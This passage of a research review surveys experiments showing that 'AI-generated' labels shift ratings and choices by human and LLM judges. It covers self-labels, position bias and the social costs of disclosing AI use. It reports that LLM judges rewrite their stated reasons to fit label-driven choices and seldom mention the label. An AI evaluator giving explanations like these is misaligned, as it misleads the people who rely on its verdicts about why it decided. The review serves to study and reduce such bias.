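| 14 models, all 14 models' versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The last column shows the bias. In the first experiment, the models' gap was 2.5 times the human gap, and all 13 models were more biased than the average person. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, was the most extreme, but leaving it out barely changes the average. In the second experiment, the gap ranged from -6.7 to 70 points across pairs of rater and writer.

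Queneau's fame doesn't explain the models' result, because the gap was about as large when Haverals and Martin used plain labels without names, and when they compared "written by a human" with "written by an award-winning AI". The gap persisted when they turned off the randomness in the models' output, and the models were still 2.3 to 2.7 times as biased as people when they dropped any one of the 30 styles.

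Inattention probably doesn't explain why people were less biased. They took about 90 seconds to reach a verdict with labels and 116 without, so they seem to have noticed the labels and used them to decide faster.

### Small shifts in ratings, large shifts in choices

Labels also affect models that rate one text at a time. Sun, Wu and colleagues (*Label Effects*, 2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o. They labelled answers of both kinds "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". Forty people's trust ratings averaged 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher trust ratings under the human label, and the difference was significant for most.

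Popov tested whether a filename alone can change AI raters' scores. In the larger of two experiments, three models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) scored the writing quality of 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10. Each text stayed the same while its filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Catherine" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Filenames with the names of AI models lowered the scores by 0.11 to 0.13 points compared with filenames with the names of people.

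That is just over 1% of the scale, less than the 2% to 4% typical of news experiments with people. It seems to contradict Haverals and Martin, but a small shift in ratings can decide many close choices. Suppose that a model would give two texts the same average score, and that a human label on one and an AI label on the other open a gap of 0.12 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for the same document under the same filename vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the model simply preferred the text with the higher score, it would choose the human-labelled one with probability

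Φ(0.12 / (0.15 × √2)) = Φ(0.57) = 0.71,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Swapping the labels would lower its chance of choosing that text to 0.29. A shift of 0.12 points in the ratings would therefore appear as a gap of more than 40 points in the choices.

People disagree far more about the same text. With a label effect of d = 0.25, the formula gives probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, a gap of 14 points, which is almost exactly what Haverals and Martin found for people. The calculation overstates the effect on models, because many pairs differ in quality by far more than 0.12 points, and the label then doesn't change the verdict. But it shows how labels may move a model's scores less than a person's and still decide more of its verdicts, so whether models are more biased than people depends on which of the two is measured.

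Filenames can also shift scores on individual documents by much more than the average shows. Popov's other experiment used four documents he had written without AI, and each model scored each document 152 times under each filename. Compared with a plain filename or one containing "Sergey", filenames containing the names of AI models lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, but raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12. On a single document, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring filenames reached 0.39 for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet. Sonnet's gap was nearly half the difference between its average scores for the best and worst documents.

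Popov calculated how much of the variation caused by filenames was the same from document to document. On the AI-written texts, it was about 63% for Sol and Argon but only 18% for Sonnet. Sonnet's slight average penalty for AI names is therefore a poor guide to how such a name would affect its rating of any one essay.

In a small test with one document, the effect of a filename crediting Claude also depended on how the document reached the model. The filename raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov sent the text through a service that connects to many models. It made no difference when he supplied the text through Claude's own software, and it lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when he uploaded a file there. One document is weak evidence, but a company that tests its AI rater in one setting and uses it in another shouldn't assume the results carry over.

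### Judging logic

In *Label Over Logic?*, labels changed people's ratings much more than models' ratings. Each of 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalisation. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels and were given the same explanation of what the labels meant.

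People rated fallacious comments as more logical when the label credited a human (3.35 out of 5) than when it credited AI (2.53) or when there was no label (2.40). The label "written by human with AI assistance" had the same effect as the human label. Ratings of sound comments hardly changed with the label. The labels had a small overall effect on the AI models' ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. This was also true when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators.

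The label's effect on people is unusually large, at about 20% of the scale, which is one reason the models' ratings look so steady by comparison. That steadiness still needs explaining, because labels do shift models' ratings in other experiments. The use of newer models can't be the whole explanation, since Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both gave higher trust ratings under the human label. The experiments asked different questions. An author's identity is relevant to how far to trust a health answer, but not to whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

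The rating format may also matter. The models in the fallacy experiment rated one comment at a time, while those in Haverals and Martin's study saw both labels side by side and had to choose between them.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that the task matters. Six models chose between pairs of answers to factual questions and between pairs of stories, 100 pairs of each, with both items in a pair labelled. Like Haverals and Martin, the researchers measured how much the models' choices changed when the labels "written by a human author" and "generated by a large language model" were swapped. For the stories, the change ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3, with an average of about 21. For the factual answers, it was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Six points is a net change of six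 verdicts in 100, too few to be sure about any one model, but all the models leaned towards the human label.

A clear rule protects raters from bias toward the human label only if they can check whether a text follows it. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, here a text written without the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. People chose it less often when it was labeled human (6 of 33) than when it was labeled AI (12 of 31). The models did the opposite, choosing it in 23 of 36 runs with the human label and 11 of 38 with the AI label. Models are bad at counting letters, so they judged the text by taste, and one praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter throughout.

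### Labels for one AI or another

Not every AI label has the same effect on an AI rater. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the label credits the rater itself. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The models wrote nothing themselves, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

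The ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a model had scored almost equally without labels, one its own and one by another model. They showed the model each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Models scored selections 0.43 points higher when the label said the selection was their own. The selection's true source had no significant effect.

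All ten models gave higher scores to work labelled "your own" than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised the score under the first label and lowered it under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and also raised novelty scores, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

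Both of these labels credit an AI, so the experiment doesn't measure a penalty for AI work as such. But its results do mean that the effect of "AI-generated" could depend on whose work the rater thinks it is. Popov found that raters had no consistent preference for human-written documents that carried their own name. When raters scored texts written by their own model family, Gemini 4 Argon gave 0.16 points more if the filename contained its own name rather than a rival's. The difference was only 0.02 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and wasn't significant for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

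AI raters can also judge a text differently depending on which model is named as its author. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post for ten titles. The models then voted for the best post on each title with true labels, with false labels and without labels. A post was more likely to get votes when it was labeled "Claude" and less likely when it was labeled "Gemini", whichever model had written it. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes under true labels, but 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes without labels and 11% with true labels.

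Vote shares moved by up to 50 points, while quality ratings moved by at most 12% of the scale. Labels again changed choices more than ratings, because even a small lead is enough to win a vote for the best of three. The experiment used only ten titles, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat, and the models are from 2025. Still, it suggests that when named models compete, their names can decide the ranking.

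### A taste for AI text without labels

These label effects are separate from the effect of the source itself, which often points the other way. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models which of two products to recommend, or which of two papers to include in a literature review. The two descriptions covered the same product or paper, one written by a person and the other by a model, with no labels. The models mostly chose the item with the AI-written description.

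Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 2025 journal version of Laurito and colleagues' research, which covers 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time. It is therefore hard to argue that the AI product descriptions were simply better, unless the models recognised strengths that people missed. That argument is easier to make for paper abstracts, because people in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's, by 60% to 32%, with the rest having no preference. Laurito and colleagues accordingly call their result for papers inconclusive. Their human judges were research assistants, so neither comparison is a precise guide to what the public would choose.

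Żatuchin found little sign that models recognise and favour their own prose. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of the text and the habits of the chooser would predict (95% interval -0.8 to 4.6). The study would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference. Chae and colleagues found a similar result. Seven of their ten models gave their own unlabelled selections higher average scores than other models' selections, but this advantage vanished after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each rater, and left out two models that gave nearly everything the same score. The models seem to share a preference for AI writing in general.

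An AI label can therefore offset part of a text's existing advantage. The ratings from the 40 people in the health experiment show how the two effects combine.

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's answer | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o's answer | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered an answer's rating by 0.11 to 0.14 points, but GPT-4o's answers started about 0.23 points ahead. With every label correct, GPT-4o still outscored the professionals, 3.78 to 3.67. The eight models also rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals'. In the style exercises, the 13 models had no preference between GPT-4 and Queneau when they saw no labels. GPT-4 therefore had no lead to offset the label's effect, and true labels cut its share of wins to 29.8%.

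A shop that uses a model to write its product descriptions and doesn't label them could gain a large advantage with AI shopping assistants. Neither Laurito and colleagues nor Żatuchin tested labels, so we don't know how much of that advantage a label would remove.

### Reasons that follow the label

People who use AI raters often ask for a short explanation with each verdict, hoping it will expose bad verdicts. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of these explanations. In each pair, the same model had judged the same two passages, once with true labels and once with the labels swapped.

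The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Some of these changes must be chance, since models don't always repeat their own verdicts. But the share of pairs in which it chose the AI version rose by 25.8 points, so it switched to the text with the human label in about 29% of pairs and away from it in only about 3%. Random changes should go both ways equally often, so the labels account for most of the 32.5%.

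When the labels were swapped, the models sometimes used the same argument to support a different passage. Among cases where a model's explanations in both conditions mentioned whether a passage followed the rules of its style, this happened 30% of the time. The rate was about the same for vocabulary and fit with the genre, but 13% for novelty and 9% for clarity. For example, GPT-4o Mini praised the imaginative setting of Queneau's science-fiction version under the true label, but faulted the same passage for veering into the absurd under the AI label.

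When the model's choice changed, at least one of its reasons changed sides in 96% of cases, but when the choice stayed the same, almost none did. We would expect this if the model writes its explanation to fit a choice it has already made, and in this experiment the choice came first. If so, the explanation is good evidence of which passage the model picked but poor evidence of why.

Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often the models' explanations mentioned the labels. Every model mentioned labels about human or AI authorship in 2% of its explanations or fewer. This is unsurprising where the label rarely changed the verdict, but Gemma 3 mentioned authorship in only 1.5% of its explanations even though swapping the labels moved its choices between stories by 45 points. Models do mention some other labels. For example, when the labels were "educated" and "uneducated", Qwen3 referred to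 the author's education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers. Models seem particularly unlikely to mention that a person or an AI wrote the text.

In the same experiments, models preferred answers credited to a human over answers credited to a language model, and preferred both over answers credited to "an unknown source". GPT-4o, the only model for which Marioriyad and colleagues report results with the label "human expert", favoured that label most. On the factual questions, replacing "expert" with "unknown" moved its choices by 18 points, compared with 7 for replacing "human" and 4 for replacing "language model". An AI rater may therefore penalise an answer less for being labelled as AI-written than for appearing to hide its source, although a label saying the source is unknown is odder than no label.

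### Why labels move AI raters

Haverals and Martin suggest that models have absorbed human attitudes from the writing they are trained on. If that writing often mentions AI-made work alongside criticism, a model will tend to produce criticism when its input includes the words "AI-generated". This would explain why all 13 models they tested leaned the same way, since companies train their models on similar text.

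Absorbing prejudice from human writing does not fully explain the label effect. That writing is full of prejudice about gender and ethnicity, yet labels giving an author's gender or ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects in the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, while labels for education, age and date had large ones. Developers may have trained models to ignore gender and ethnicity because those prejudices are widely recognized as wrong, and may not have thought to do the same for AI authorship. If so, they should be able to fix the label effect with similar training.

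Preference training is a second possible cause of the bias. After a model has learned from text, developers typically show people pairs of its answers and reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. Haverals and Martin argue that this teaches models to treat human judgment, and perhaps human work, as the standard, which could explain why models are more biased than people. Sun and colleagues similarly worry that training on human preferences passes on human shortcuts. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing the same model before and after preference training. A simpler explanation for the larger gap in models' choices is that their ratings vary less than people's, so the same small bias decides more of their choices.

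Raters may instead use the label as a shortcut when quality is hard to judge. This is consistent with labels shifting ratings more for stories than for factual answers, and having only a small effect on judgments of logic. Sun and colleagues looked for this shortcut in six openly available models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each input word contributes to the model's next step. Per word, the label got more attention than the answer, and a human label got more than an AI label. Similarly, people's eyes fixed on the human label more often than on the AI label, and they looked at the answer more when it was labeled as AI.

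The resemblance is suggestive, but attention is a poor measure of influence here, because a meaningless placeholder label drew more attention than either real one. The spread of the models' probabilities over the five possible scores is better evidence. It was more even with the AI label than with the human label or the placeholder, which produced similar levels of uncertainty. So the meaning of "AI-generated" does affect how models arrive at a score, and it makes them less certain of it.

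None of these explanations fits Popov's results very well. A stable attitude or a consistent shortcut should shift scores in the same direction each time, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower. Some of what looks like prejudice in a single judgment is probably sensitivity to irrelevant words in the input.

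### What an evaluator can do

The simplest protection is to remove the label before the model sees the work. Sun and colleagues and Saraf and colleagues both recommend blind judging. In practice, that means deleting author names, model names and notices of AI use, and giving every file a neutral name. It also means checking the instructions, because software that has a model improve its own drafts may introduce them as "your previous answer", and Chae and colleagues found that this kind of wording raised scores. Visible labels of the kind EU law now requires will also reach the rater unless someone removes them.

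Hiding labels from AI raters removes the label effect but not their preference for AI text, because the text keeps the model's style. Żatuchin cites research in which rewriting both answers in one style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. The drawback is that rewriting also removes differences in style that the evaluator may want to judge.

If the label has to stay, or an evaluator isn't sure that every trace of it is gone, swapping labels is a good test for bias. The evaluator runs each item twice, reversing the labels the second time, and counts how often the verdict changes. Running some items twice with identical labels shows how many changes happen by chance. A small sample can miss a bias that matters. If 10% of verdicts change and the net shift towards the human label is six percentage points, an evaluator needs a little over 200 pairs for an 80% chance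 of detecting the shift.

Pairs should also appear in both orders. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, the order of the two texts decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items, and one model picked the first text 92% of the time when judging one set of descriptions. A model that always picks the first text looks impartial when its results are averaged over both orders, even though its verdicts don't depend on what the texts say.

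Popov suggests averaging over several models and several runs, which works well for errors that differ between models. On his own four documents, the effects of AI names were -0.09, +0.12 and -0.20, which average to about -0.06. On the AI-written texts, all three models gave a penalty of between 0.11 and 0.13, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Repeating a run under one filename doesn't reduce the swings on single documents either, because the filename shifts the score in the same direction every time. Averaging over several arbitrary filenames might reduce them.

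Narrow questions seem less prone to label bias than broad ones. Clarity was the reason that switched sides least often in Haverals and Martin's study, conciseness ratings changed least in Saraf and colleagues' study, and coherence changed least in Chae and colleagues' study. Software should check any rule it can. A few lines of code would have found the nine forbidden letters in GPT-4's lipogram, regardless of its label.

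A model's stated reasons don't show that it ignored the label, because most of them would seem sensible to someone reading them one at a time. The label's influence is visible only when the same model has explained the same comparison under both labels, so explanations are most useful as part of the swap test.

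## Is a lower rating a bias or a reasonable inference?

A lower rating can be either a bias or a reasonable inference. Readers have some reason to let the label influence their rating when they can't check the text themselves, but little when they can. By that standard, the penalty looks mostly like bias for literary style, may be reasonable for news, and is supported by some evidence for scientific papers.

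### Combining the work with the label

Schwitzgebel's argument that authorship is evidence fits a formula from labour economics. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, considered employers who can't observe an applicant's skill directly, but know the applicant's test score and the average skill of the applicant's group. The best guess is a weighted average of the two. For someone rating a text, it becomes

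rating = w × what the rater sees in the work + (1 - w) × what the rater expects from that kind of author.

Suppose a text looks like a 7 out of 10 to a reader who expects a 6 from people and a 5 from AI. The reader's rating is a weighted average, with weight w on their own impression and 1 - w on their expectation. If w = 0.5, the reader gives the text 6.5 under a human label and 6.0 under an AI label. If w = 0.9, the ratings are 6.9 and 6.8. The gap is always (1 - w) times the difference in expectations.

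A reader can't reasonably pick any w they like, because it should match the reliability of their own impression:

w = (spread of true quality)² / [(spread of true quality)² + (spread of the reader's errors)²],

where each spread is a standard deviation. If texts vary in quality by 1 point and the reader's impressions are off by 1 point, w is 0.5. If careful reading cuts the errors to a third of a point, w rises to 0.9. So a rushed reader should rely on the label more than one with an hour to spare, which is Schwitzgebel's point about limited time.

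A reader can be right on average and still treat good work harshly. Suppose that AI texts average 5 and human texts average 6, and that the reader gives equal weight to a text's own quality and its group's average (w = 0.5). An AI text and a human text that both deserve a 7 will then typically get 6.0 and 6.5. Each rating is the reader's best available guess, but the AI text gets half a point less than an equally good human text because other AI texts are worse.

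### When the gap is a mistake

The reader's expectation may be wrong or out of date. If AI texts have improved and now average 6, a reader who still expects 5 gives them half a point too little at w = 0.5. Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes would last among employers, because firms that misjudge workers lose out to firms that don't. But readers rarely find out whether an article was accurate, and wrong beliefs can persist when people get little feedback on their decisions (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019, *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*).

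People may also credit humans with AI's best work. In the online picture test in *Beauty Is Human*, some participants chose an AI-made picture as their favourite. Among those most hostile to AI art, 80% believed that a human had made it, compared with 56% among those keenest on AI art. The organiser had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects, so the test doesn't show how good the average AI picture is. But someone who remembers the bad AI pictures as AI-made and the good ones as human-made will keep expecting little from AI, however much it improves.

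The gap is also a mistake if the reader can fully observe the quality, because then w = 1 and the label should make no difference. For example, a reader can count a poem's lines, so the label shouldn't affect their judgment of whether it has fourteen.

Finally, the reader may count the label twice. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) calls this "double updating". A reader interprets an unclear passage in the light of what they already believe, then treats that interpretation as new evidence for the belief. In the example with w = 0.5, a reader who sees a 7 under an AI label first takes it for a 6.0, then averages that with the expected 5 to get 5.5. Under the human label, the same steps lead to 6.25, so the gap between the labels grows from 0.5 to 0.75. At w = 0.9 the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.19, which is still small, and it disappears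 when the evidence is perfectly clear.

People do seem to interpret evidence according to what they already believe. Fryer and colleagues had more than 600 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Those who began with opposite extreme views differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summaries. More than half of the participants ended up further from the average opinion on at least one topic.

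### When the gap is reasonable

Most readers can't check the facts in an article about a flood in another country. If AI-written articles contain more errors than human-written ones, readers should believe an AI-written article a little less, even when that particular article is correct.

Readers may also have reason to rate a work lower when they don't know who is accountable for it. If the only information they have is an "AI-generated" label, they don't know whether anyone takes responsibility for the work, as Schuklenk wants a guarantor to do for journal articles. Readers who can't check the claims themselves may reasonably lower their rating for that reason. If so, naming a responsible editor should restore most of the lost rating.

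A reader may also value human work because a person made it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic models, separates "taste-based" discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, from "statistical" discrimination, where employers use group identity to estimate productivity. A reader with a taste for human work adds a fixed bonus to its rating, say 0.5 points, however good the work is. The bonus doesn't depend on any belief about quality, so it isn't a mistake about quality. Discriminating against job applicants in this way wrongs them. A text has no right to equal treatment, but the person who disclosed using AI still gets a lower rating.

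### Telling the causes apart

A single rating gap isn't enough to identify its cause. A gap of 0.5 could come from a reader with w = 0.5 who expects AI texts to be a point worse, or from a reader who expects no difference but gives human work a bonus of 0.5. Bohren and colleagues show that researchers who assume people's beliefs are accurate will mistake wrong beliefs for dislike. They reviewed nearly three decades of discrimination research in ten journals and found that fewer than 7% of the papers allowed for wrong beliefs in their analysis.

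To find out why evaluators give lower ratings to work labeled "AI-generated", researchers could ask them what they believe, give them more information about each case, and tell them the true averages. The weighted-average model predicts a different pattern for each cause of the lower ratings.

| Cause of the gap | If the reader can check the work fully | If the reader learns the true averages |
|---|---|---|
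| Accurate expectation | Disappears | Stays the same |
| Wrong or outdated expectation | Disappears | Moves to the correct size |
| Label counted twice | Disappears | Stays too large |
| Human work valued for its own sake | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Blind ratings help show whether readers' expectations of AI texts are accurate. If people rate AI texts as highly as human texts when neither is labeled, readers who expect AI texts to look worse are wrong. But blind ratings measure only what readers can see. The higher blind ratings that Altay and Gilardi's participants gave ChatGPT's headlines don't show that those headlines were more accurate.

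Another sign of bias is that the same feature counts in a text's favor under one label and against it under the other. If a reader finds invented words imaginative under a human label and silly under an AI label, the label has probably affected how they judge the evidence as well as their expectations. This test works for qualities of the text itself. It can mislead when readers use a feature to infer something they can't observe in the text, because the same feature may mean different things from different authors.

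### Literary style

Style is almost entirely visible in the text, so the label should matter little. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, readers who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages to Queneau's. Readers who knew this and were unsure of their own judgment should have leaned towards the passage labelled as AI, but true labels moved readers towards Queneau.

Preferring human writing doesn't justify that shift, because the question was about matching a style. Some readers may reasonably have deferred to Queneau as a famous stylist, though labeling GPT-4's passages as his also drew readers to them.

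The lipogram is the best test of the label where quality can be checked. Labeling GPT-4's rule-breaking version as human-written gave it no advantage among people, as the model predicts. In three other styles, including one that describes everything by touch, false human labels raised the share of people choosing GPT-4's version by more than 30 percentage points. But each comparison rests on about 30 people per label, so chance alone would typically move it by about 12 points in either direction, and the contrast between styles is only suggestive.

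Haverals and Martin didn't ask people for their reasons, so only the AI raters can be tested for changing criteria. The AI raters did reverse their criteria, and at least 85% of the reversals favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written. The penalty in this experiment looks mostly like bias for both AI raters and people.

For fiction, it is less clear whether a lower rating is a bias when readers are asked if they would recommend a story. Todasco and Cesare found that the label's effect on readers' answers depended on their attitude to AI. This could reflect taste, which is a legitimate reason not to recommend a story. But people who like AI may also expect it to write better stories, and the experiment can't separate taste from expectation.

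### News accuracy

Readers can check very little of a news story, so using the label to judge it is reasonable in principle. The model also explains why Altay and Gilardi's label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, and why it lowered ratings of human-written headlines mislabeled as AI-generated. A reader who believes the label and can't check the headline can't tell which labeled headlines deserve an exception.

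It is harder to say whether the penalty is the right size. If Wang and colleagues' readers gave equal weight to the article and their expectations, the accuracy penalty of 0.163 points means they expected AI articles to be about 0.33 points less accurate. If they gave the article 90% of the weight, they must have expected a difference of about 1.6 points. Judging whether either expectation was justified would require the actual error rates of comparable AI and human articles, which the experiment didn't measure.

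Some evidence suggests that readers' expectations of AI are not well founded. The short explanation of generative AI removed about two thirds of the penalty that Wang and colleagues found. It contained no information about the article's accuracy, so it must have changed what readers expected from AI or how they felt about it. A well-founded expectation shouldn't shrink that much after a few sentences.

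Labels can also lead people away from correct answers. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Walker and colleagues in which students preferred correct AI answers when the sources were hidden but favoured human experts when they saw labels. Trusting an expert over a chatbot may still be a sensible rule for students who can't check the answer.

### Scientific papers

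AI use has been useful evidence in judging some papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to detect help from a language model. Among papers without signs of AI, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers it went with a lower chance. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference.

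It may be reasonable for a reviewer to treat elaborate prose as a good sign in a human-written paper and a warning sign in an AI-assisted one. Writing complex sentences used to require some command of the subject, but a model can now write them about almost any result.

But this evidence may be circular, because Kusumegi and colleagues measure quality by reviewers' decisions. If reviewers marked down papers that sounded like AI, part of the reversal would be the penalty itself. The data also predate reasoning models, so an expectation based on the data may be out of date. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health-informatics articles, suggests that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. However, those articles are in the PubMed index, so most had probably already passed peer review, and the weakest preprints would be missing.

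Readers of an abstract can't see the experiments behind it. Akpinar and colleagues tested how much readers rely on authorship. Their 69 participants, most with doctorates and all with some background in machine learning or related subjects, rated abstracts written by people, written by a small AI model, or written by people and edited by the model. About half knew which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and 35 of their 98 guesses were right, about what chance would produce.

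On a trust scale from -2 to 2, the fully AI-written abstracts averaged 0.51 when readers had to guess the source and 0.54 when they knew it. Human abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.78, and edited ones from 0.28 to 0.83. Disclosure seems to have raised trust in abstracts that a person originally wrote, without lowering trust in the AI abstracts. This fits the accountability argument better than it fits a general dislike of AI. But the sample was small, and having to guess may have made readers suspicious of every abstract.

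For papers, then, it is reasonable for reviewers to discount the polish and look harder at the methods, but it isn't reasonable to mark down results they have already verified. Reviewers may have less time to verify results, though. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. If reviewing hours don't grow to match, each paper gets less scrutiny and w falls. The label should then get more weight, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

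### When meaning depends on who speaks

Some literary theorists would object to treating the author as a clue to quality, because they see the author as part of what a text means. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine waves that leave a Wordsworth poem on the sand. They argue that if nobody meant anything by the marks, the marks only resemble language. *Against Theory, now with bots!* applies this argument to chatbots and criticises legal scholars who would protect machine speech because its recipients find it meaningful.

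Readers find more meaning in a text when they believe a person wrote it. Haverals and Martin cite a 1991 experiment by Gibbs, Kushner and Mills, in which people read the same metaphors credited to either a famous poet or a computer program. When the metaphors were credited to the poet, people rated them as more meaningful, understood them faster and found richer interpretations. A reader who learns that AI wrote a poem may therefore find less meaning in it, which is a real loss.

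Other theorists deny that intention matters this much. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) quotes the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley, who wrote in 1946 that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. The 2026 paper suggests that readers could learn to interpret machine-written texts without asking what anyone meant. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), trained readers couldn't tell who had written the poems. It concludes that authorship may change a poem's meaning, but readers don't need it to appreciate the poem.

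Ratings of accuracy or style don't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because they don't concern what the author meant. If Knapp and Michaels are right and machine text isn't language at all, the consistent response is to refuse to rate the article rather than to rate it 0.163 points lower.

Testimony is an exception. "I was on the bridge when it collapsed" can be true only if a real person was there to say it. If AI invented the witness, the label shows that the sentence is false, however plausible the details. The same applies to a product review that describes using the product, or a condolence letter that describes grief.

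Many rating forms ask only for "overall quality", and readers may reasonably disagree about whether that includes having a human author. Researchers could ask separately how accurate the work is, how well it is written, and how much it matters to the reader that a person made it. A penalty that appeared only in the last answer would be a preference, but it would be hard to defend rating a text's spelling lower because of the label.

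## What disclosure costs the person who discloses

A lower rating matters most when it affects a person, such as when a designer loses a client, an applicant misses out on a job, or a conference rejects a researcher's paper. In experiments, people think less of those who use AI at work, even when the work is the same. For researchers, the penalty seems to depend on what they disclose. AI reviewers have not clearly penalized AI help with writing or code, but some mark a paper down if an AI agent ran the experiments, and the lower score can be enough to get it rejected.

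### Trust and competence

The 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann involved more than 5,000 people, including students, investors, legal analysts and hiring managers. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, gives some of the figures. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output, didn't prevent the drop. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves. However, it fell more when someone else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

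These percentages look much larger than the 2% to 4% drops in the news experiments, partly because of how researchers calculate them. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. That drop is 15% of 2.81 but would be only 7% of the length of a seven-point scale.

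The drop is still larger in standard deviations than most label effects on text (d = 0.46). But with 94 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be very small. People also tend to expect managers to write dismissal letters themselves, so disclosing AI use may hurt a manager more there than in most other settings. When the same researchers described a manager who used ChatGPT to screen job applicants, 54 of 130 people saw nothing socially inappropriate in telling others about it.

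People who use AI can also seem less competent and hard-working. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes in more detail. In one experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the other groups, so the lower ratings were at least partly specific to AI help.

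Another experiment tested whether these impressions affect hiring. People acting as managers chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, and their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed a task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the non-user, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user. In a final experiment with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it.

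An applicant usually doesn't know whether the person reading the application uses AI, so disclosing AI use is risky. The risk may be smaller for people with an established reputation, since participants in these experiments knew almost nothing else about the employees they judged. Participants learned about the AI use from the researchers, so the experiments measure the penalty for being a known AI user and can't show whether people get any credit for disclosing it themselves.

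### Do some people pay more?

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated a software engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, so a disclosure rule that treated everyone alike could still harm them more. According to HKU CAMO, the University of Hong Kong research centre that published the study, the 1,026 participating engineers judged the same Python code in every condition.

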